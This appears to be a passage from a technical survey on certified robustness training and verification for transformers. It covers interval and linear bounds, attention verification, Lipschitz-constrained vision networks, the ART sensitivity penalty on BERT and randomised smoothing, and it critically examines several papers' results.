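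This exactness ends at the first attention layer, because later layers no longer have a short list of possible vectors. For tokens that vary in boxes, finding one head's worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method can always estimate that worst case to within 1/200 of the output range, even for heads whose score varies by only 1.12 to 2. Tighter bounds therefore cannot remove the need to train heads that are easy to verify.

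**BuFFeT** improves linear bounds on the products of queries and keys. Besides the upper plane U₁ that Shi and colleagues use, there is an equally valid plane U₂ on the other side. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* mixes them:

$$U^*=(1-\alpha)\,U_1+\alpha\,U_2, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

In the earlier example, where the query entry lies between −1 and 2 and the key entry between −3 and 1, the largest product is 3. U₁ alone gives an upper bound of 6 and U₂ alone gives 11, but the mixed plane with α = 0.3 gives exactly 3. The optimiser Adam searches for good values of α by following the gradient of the final margin bound. On six-layer transformers, the method verified perturbations up to 3.6 times as large as the older planes could. On film reviews with one-layer transformers, the two performed about equally well.

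Tuning α for every training sentence would require many extra bound computations per step. Each product in each sentence has its own best α, so the network can't learn one set and reuse it. A faster variant chooses between α = 0 and α = 1 with a rule like CROWN's, which would bring back the jumps. The published rule compares the sizes of the two ends of the range of U₁ − U₂, but both sizes always equal the product of the two interval widths. The rule is therefore always at its switching point, unless the software computes the range differently.

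### Loose at the start or hard to optimise

The best argument for tighter bounds is that intervals loosen much faster than linear bounds as depth increases. On Shi and colleagues' Yelp networks, adding a second layer shrank the radius that IBP could certify more than a thousandfold, but shrank the radius from linear bounds only about threefold. Warm-up can start with a tiny perturbation, but the perturbation must eventually reach full size, and a deep transformer may not be able to tighten its intervals quickly enough. Convolutional networks are a poor guide here because, unlike transformers, they do not multiply uncertain numbers together.

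Xu and colleagues' results on SST-2 are less encouraging. Using linear bounds during warm-up raised verified accuracy by at most 0.8 points, and keeping them until the end of training did not raise it further. Tighter bounds at test time could add at most another 1.1 points. Any larger benefit would have to come from clean accuracy, which could rise because a network under less pressure to tighten its intervals can fit the data better. But the one-layer model lost only 3.5 points of clean accuracy, so it has little room for improvement.

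Vertex-Softmax seems the best candidate because it avoids the slope choices and switching rule that make linear bounds awkward to train with. It treats the softmax and the weighted average as one operation, much as IBP training already merges the last layer with the margin. Tuned planes are riskier because they bring back the more complicated dependence on the weights. This ranking is conjecture, since none of the evidence comes from training a transformer with the new bounds.

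### An experiment that would decide

The experiment would train the same transformer with one, two, three and six layers, changing only the bound in the loss at each depth. It would compare plain interval rules, intervals with Vertex-Softmax, and IBP+backward with linear bounds until the end. Each bound should have its own search for the learning rate and warm-up length, with the same number of trials, because IBP looked much worse on images before Kaulen and colleagues tuned it. Five seeds per setting would be enough to detect a difference of about half a point if results vary as little as in Xu and colleagues' runs.

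The software version also has to stay fixed. According to *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, auto_LiRPA 0.8.0 bounds the softmax as a single operation by default, whereas Xu and colleagues split it into parts. Rerunning the old training script with the current library could therefore unintentionally change the bound.

All the verifiers should then test all the networks, with an exhaustive check for budgets of one or two swaps.

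To separate the two explanations, one would also compute all three certified losses on the training data for every trained network. If the network trained with plain intervals has a lower IBP+backward loss than the network trained to minimise that loss, then better weights existed and gradient descent failed to find them, which would confirm the optimisation trouble for attention. If instead each loss is lowest for the network trained on it, and the tighter bounds give higher clean and verified accuracy by a margin that grows with depth, then the looseness of intervals was the obstacle.

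## Vision transformers and pretrained language models

Researchers have rarely applied certified training to the kinds of transformers that people use for images and language. Searches of arXiv for vision transformers or multi-layer language models trained with IBP, CROWN-IBP or a mixed loss turn up only one network, with three layers, though others may exist. Methods for larger models mostly limit how fast the output can change with the input, or penalise sensitive attention layers.

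### One small network with an interval loss

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The three-layer network is one of two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 in a benchmark from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report of a contest between verification programs. The α,β-CROWN team, which develops a leading verifier, supplied both networks, and each has roughly 70,000 parameters.

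| Property | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size in pixels | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
| ε in training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Weight of the IBP loss | 0 | 0.01 |
| Clean accuracy | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The team trained both networks mainly on images attacked with PGD and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. For the second network they added an IBP loss, which makes the objective a mixed loss like MTL-IBP. The two networks also differ in depth, patch size and ε, so comparing their clean accuracies doesn't show how much the IBP loss reduced accuracy.

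A weight of 0.01 on the IBP loss allows very loose bounds. With ten classes, a constant output has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, both on attacked images and under interval bounds, so its total loss is about 2.33. A useful network with a loss of, say, 1.3 on attacked images has a lower total as long as its IBP loss is below about 100. Such a small weight therefore avoids the collapse to a constant output that can occur in plain IBP training, but it does little to make the network provable with intervals.

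The benchmark gives no verified accuracy for either network. It excludes test images for which PGD, run with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, found a harmful change, and images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify. For each network, it uses 100 randomly chosen images from those that remain, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. The number of cases a program solves therefore measures its performance on hard images and is a poor guide to how many test images are safe.

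auto_LiRPA has computed differentiable bounds for transformers since 2020, so missing software is not the main reason for the lack of larger examples. Habit may be part of the reason. Kaulen and colleagues ran their comparison in CTRAIN, an open-source library for certified training, and used a seven-layer convolutional network for all the main experiments, which they call the de facto standard architecture for evaluating such methods. Tuning and verifying even that network takes a lot of computation. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, verification alone took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and led to the same final set of best trade-offs.

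### Verifying attention without certified training

Without certified training, the verifier has to do more to tighten the bounds, and attention makes that harder. The usual remedy for loose bounds is *branch and bound*, which splits a neuron's interval in two and tries to prove the property on each half separately. Splitting a ReLU's interval at zero removes that neuron's looseness completely, because the function is linear on each side.

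Splitting intervals never makes a product of two uncertain numbers linear. The upper plane from the earlier discussion of attention exceeds the product xy by (x − l_x)(u_y − y), which averages a quarter of the product of the two interval widths. Each time the verifier halves the interval for x, this average gap also halves, but it never reaches zero. Each attention score contains many such products, so a verifier may need a great many splits.

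Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended branch-and-bound to general nonlinear operations, and their work led to the vision transformer benchmark. Their program, GenBaB, uses existing linear bounds to estimate which neuron is worth splitting. It then looks up the splitting point in a table that it computes once for each network. The points in the table minimise the area between the upper and lower lines on both sides of the split.

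Rezazadeh and Davoodi reported verified accuracies for a complete attention block, using networks with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer but no layer normalisation. The table gives averages over five seeds, each tested on the first 100 test images. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothes in ten classes. The combined method takes the better of two margin bounds, one from CROWN and one that uses Vertex-Softmax.

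| Data and vector size | ε | Clean accuracy | Verified with CROWN | Verified with combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 32 | 0.01 | 70.8% | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 32 | 0.02 | 70.8% | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 32 | 0.03 | 70.8% | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 16 | 0.02 | 67.2% | 9.6% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, 32 | 0.005 | 34.6% | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, 32 | 0.01 | 34.6% | 0.4% | 2.6% |

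An ε of 0.01 is about 2.5/255. For perturbations near that size, the best convolutional networks reach about 65% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in colour. The attention networks classify poorly even without perturbations, so loose bounds explain only part of the difference. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.02, the narrower network has much higher verified accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy than the wider one. It also has two attention heads rather than four, so either the width or the number of heads could be responsible.

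### Limiting how fast the output can change

Another approach bounds the whole network with one number. A function f has the *Lipschitz constant* L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2 \;\le\; L\,\|x'-x\|_2$$

The double bars with a 2 stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares. If the input moves by at most ε, the vector of class scores moves by at most Lε. The difference between two scores then changes by at most √2 Lε, so the prediction is safe whenever every margin satisfies

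$$m_j(x) \;>\; \sqrt2\,L\,\epsilon$$

Checking this takes only one ordinary forward pass, because L is the same for all inputs. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid L for the network, though often a very loose one. The certified loss can use m_j − √2 Lε in place of the interval bound on the margin.

Ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Suppose a query q meets two keys, a and −a, whose values are also a and −a. The output is a·tanh(aq), and its slope at q = 0 is a². Multiplying a by ten therefore makes the output a hundred times as sensitive to q at that point, and a can be arbitrarily large.

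Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LIPSHIFT*, avoid the problem by removing attention. Their network, LipShiFT, builds on an earlier design that moves some of each patch's numbers to neighbouring patches. This shift lets information travel across the image without any queries or keys, and it never increases the distance between two inputs. They also changed the other parts of the network:

- The normalisation subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the same change that Shi and colleagues made to text transformers.
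- The activation function, MaxMin, takes numbers in pairs and sorts them, which never increases distances.
- Residual convolutions with a tighter Lipschitz bound replace the feed-forward layers.
- The affine layers start with orthogonal weights, which preserve distances.

The training loss pushes the predicted class away from all its rivals at once, using the current Lipschitz constant. As in IBP training, the perturbation grows from zero, and by the published formula it reaches full size after two thirds of the 500 passes through the data. (The accompanying text gives three quarters.)

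CertViT (Gupta and Verma, 2023) keeps a form of attention. According to Menon and colleagues, it starts from ImageNet-pretrained vision transformers whose attention scores depend on the distance between query and key instead of their product. This form has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the constant depends on the input size and is hard to bound tightly. CertViT alternates between a step that constrains the weights to lower each layer's constant and a step that restores clean accuracy.

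The table compares these networks with two residual convolutional networks, all at a Euclidean ε of 36/255. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, "Extra images" means that training also used artificial images from a generative model. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean / verified | CIFAR-100, clean / verified | Tiny-ImageNet, clean / verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | 75.1% / 33.1% | 46.2% / 9.1% | 36.3% / 2.3% |
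| LipShiFT | 71.8% / 63.2% | 43.3% / 34.1% | 36.2% / 28.1% |
| LipShiFT, extra images | 73.6% / 65.2% | 44.5% / 35.8% | – |
| LiResNet, extra images | 82.1% / 70.0% | 55.5% / 41.5% | 46.7% / 33.6% |
| CHORD LiResNet, extra images | 87.0% / 78.1% | 62.1% / 50.1% | 48.4% / 37.0% |

LipShiFT's verified accuracy is far above CertViT's, but LipShiFT resembles a transformer only in its overall layout, so its result is not evidence about certifying attention. The layout has no apparent advantage either. CHORD LiResNet, with the same 49 million parameters and extra images, reaches a verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 that is 12.9 points higher than LipShiFT's.

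A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself show that a network is robust. Doubling all the class scores doubles both the constant and the margins, so only their ratio matters. On CIFAR-10, LipShiFT's constant is 192 when trained without extra images and 427 with them, yet the network trained with them has higher verified accuracy.

LipShiFT's correction for dropout looks doubtful. Dropout randomly sets some numbers to zero during training, and Menon and colleagues multiply the finished network's Lipschitz constant by 1 minus the dropout rate. They don't prove that the smaller number is still an upper bound. In PyTorch, which they use, dropout does nothing once training is over, so the finished network should keep its full constant. At a dropout rate of 0.6, the correction would make the certified distance 2.5 times as large. In their tests, that rate gave the highest verified accuracy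 and the lowest clean accuracy, and they attribute this to the correction.

Attack results are consistent with the certificate. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, LipShiFT's accuracy is 65.0% under AutoAttack, a strong suite of attacks, which is above the verified 63.2%. This doesn't show that the proof is valid, because an invalid proof can also give a figure below the accuracy under attack. The verified accuracies therefore need to be recalculated without the dropout factor.

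### Why the percentages do not share a scale

LipShiFT's 63% on CIFAR-10 can't be compared directly with the 35% that IBP training reaches at ε = 8/255, because the two figures cover different changes to the image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. A Euclidean limit of 36/255 allows one of them to change by 36 brightness steps, or all of them by about 0.65 steps each. The box at ε = 8/255 allows every number to change by eight steps at once, which is a Euclidean distance of 443/255.

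Neither guarantee implies the other, because a proof for the box doesn't cover a 36-step change to a single value, and a proof for the Euclidean limit covers a box only up to ε = 0.65/255. One could rank two networks by testing both against the same set of changes, but not by comparing their published percentages.

Swapping six words in a text has no equivalent pixel distance in an image. Two papers on synonym swaps may also use different synonym lists, and a network can look more robust only because it was evaluated with a shorter list.

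Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that any such guarantee holds only for the type of change it was computed for. For example, a certificate for small pixel changes usually doesn't cover a slight rotation of the image. They also point out that a certificate shows only that a prediction stays constant, not that the prediction is correct.

### A penalty on sensitive attention

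Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, applied interval arithmetic to BERT-base, a pretrained language model with twelve layers. They bound the slopes of attention and leave the final margin alone. Let Z_if be entry f of the attention output for token i, and X_jg entry g of the input for token j. Their *attention sensitivity tensor* A contains an upper bound on every partial derivative over the permitted inputs:

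$$\left|\frac{\partial Z_{if}}{\partial X_{jg}}\right| \;\le\; A_{ifjg}$$

The published algorithm computes intervals for the queries, keys, values, scores and attention weights, and then for the terms of the derivative. Its softmax bounds divide the largest possible exponential by the smallest possible sum, as if the two were unrelated. In the two-token example at ±0.1, this gives an upper bound of 1.57 on the attention weight, the same as bounding one operation at a time.

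The training loss, with a weight λ between 0 and 1, is

$$(1-\lambda)\,L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{\text{layers}}\;\sum_{i,f,j,g}A_{ifjg}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unchanged input. The second adds up the sensitivities of the attention layers without following a perturbation through the whole network, so the total is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss. ART is therefore not certified training in the sense used here, although it uses some of the same arithmetic.

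Bouri and colleagues measured its robustness on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, with attacks that replace words or alter their spelling. They ran each attack on 1,000 randomly chosen reviews.

| Network | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| BERT with ART | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% |

These percentages are accuracies under attack, not verified accuracies, so a more thorough search might lower them. On the same network, BERT-Attack lowers accuracy to 72.9%, so the result depends heavily on the attack. On QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, ART's accuracy is 64.5% under TextFooler and about 43% under the other two attacks.

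ART's reported training time is hard to reconcile with its algorithm. For a text of 128 tokens, the tensor of one attention head has about 800 million entries, and BERT has 144 heads. Yet one pass through the training data took 4.52 minutes with ART and 4.48 with ordinary training. The software presumably computes something that takes much less computation than the full tensor.

The penalty may also work by making attention almost irrelevant. Bouri and colleagues report that ART lowered the sum of all the bounds in one layer of a vision transformer from 833 to 0.04. If these are true upper bounds, changing every number that enters the layer by 1 would change all its outputs by at most 0.04 in total. The layer would contribute almost the same output for every image, the kind of partial collapse that seemed possible for IBP training. If the reported numbers are only approximations, the layer's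 output may still depend on the image.

The clean accuracies are also puzzling, because most other values of λ in the appendix give more than 99% on IMDB, compared with 92.1% for ordinary BERT. These may be accuracies on training data, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### What ART's appendix certifies

The appendix derives a certified distance for the input embeddings:

$$\epsilon \;\le\; \frac{m(x)}{\big\|\nabla_Z h_c \cdot A\big\|_q}$$

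Here m is the margin between the predicted class and its closest rival, and ∇_Z h_c is the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the attention output. The subscript q denotes the norm paired with the one used for ε; for Euclidean distance, both are Euclidean. The approach resembles the Lipschitz certificate but uses a separate sensitivity for each input.

Using this formula, Bouri and colleagues report that 99.4% of IMDB predictions stay the same within a distance of 0.1, and 93.8% within a distance of 1. They call this certified accuracy, but it includes wrong predictions. If the certificates were valid, verified accuracy in the usual sense would lie between 85.7% and 91.9% at a distance of 1.

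However, the proof is incomplete because it bounds how far the predicted class's score can fall but does not account for another class's score rising. Suppose the scores are 3 and 1, a margin of 2, and each can change by 1.5. The predicted class's score can then fall to 1.5 while the other rises to 2.5, which changes the prediction even though neither score moved by as much as the margin.

The formula also evaluates the slope at the unchanged input, while the proof requires the slope at an unknown point between the two inputs. In a network with many layers, the slope can differ greatly between those points. A further step lets positive and negative terms cancel where the bound requires their absolute values. The experiments also use an approximation of the sensitivity term. The reported figures are therefore estimates of stability, not proofs.

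An illustration of synonyms for "fantastic" places BERT's word vectors on a flat plane, draws circles for the certified distances and treats words inside a circle as safe. But flattening the vectors can only shorten distances, so a word inside the circle may lie outside the certified region. The distances from several swaps also combine, so six swaps of distance 1 each give a total Euclidean distance of √6, or about 2.4.

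### Starting from pretrained weights

Pretraining finds weights that predict well, without any reason to make bounds tight. A calculation shows how far such weights may be from what IBP needs. Take an affine layer with 768 inputs, the size of BERT's vectors, and random weights that keep ordinary inputs at a steady size. It multiplies the radius of an interval by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 768}{\pi}}\approx 22$$

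An attention layer applies the value and output matrices in sequence, so even with fixed attention weights the radius grows by a factor of about 490. Over twelve layers the factor is about 10³², before counting softmax or the feed-forward layers. Pretrained weights are not random, so this is only a rough guide. But in Shi and colleagues' Yelp networks, each added layer reduced the certified radius by a factor of roughly 300 to 1,400, which is of the same order as the estimated 490 per layer.

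Warm-up would have to start from an extremely small perturbation, and training would then have to change the weights until the bounds became usable. That conflicts with ordinary fine-tuning, which keeps weight changes small to preserve what the network learned in pretraining. If IBP training needs the weight signs to line up as they do in ReLU networks, it may have to overwrite much of that knowledge. The special initialisation that helps convolutional networks would not help here, because it would replace the pretrained weights before training began.

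Layer normalisation is another obstacle. The transformers trained with interval bounds omit its division by the standard deviation, but BERT was pretrained with it. Removing the division changes the scale of the activations in every later layer, so BERT would probably need a good deal of further pretraining to work again.

CertViT's results are consistent with this. On Tiny-ImageNet, it has the same clean accuracy as LipShiFT, which starts from orthogonal weights, but it verifies only 2.3% of the images, compared with 28.1% for LipShiFT. But this is weak evidence about pretraining, because CertViT also keeps attention and uses a different training method.

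Instead of starting from BERT's pretrained weights, certified training could teach a small transformer to imitate the output probabilities of a fine-tuned BERT, much as the student in AD-CERT imitates an adversarially trained teacher. It is an open question whether a network small enough to verify could learn much of what BERT has learned.

Randomised smoothing sidesteps the weights altogether. As Cullen and colleagues explain, it works with almost any architecture because it only needs the network's answers to many noisy copies of an input. For images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the certified Euclidean distance is

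$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

Here p₁ is a lower confidence bound on the winning class's share of the votes, p₂ is an upper confidence bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and bounds of 90% and 10%, the distance is about 0.32, more than twice the 36/255 used for LipShiFT. The guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, and it covers the vote over noisy copies but not a single run of the pretrained network.
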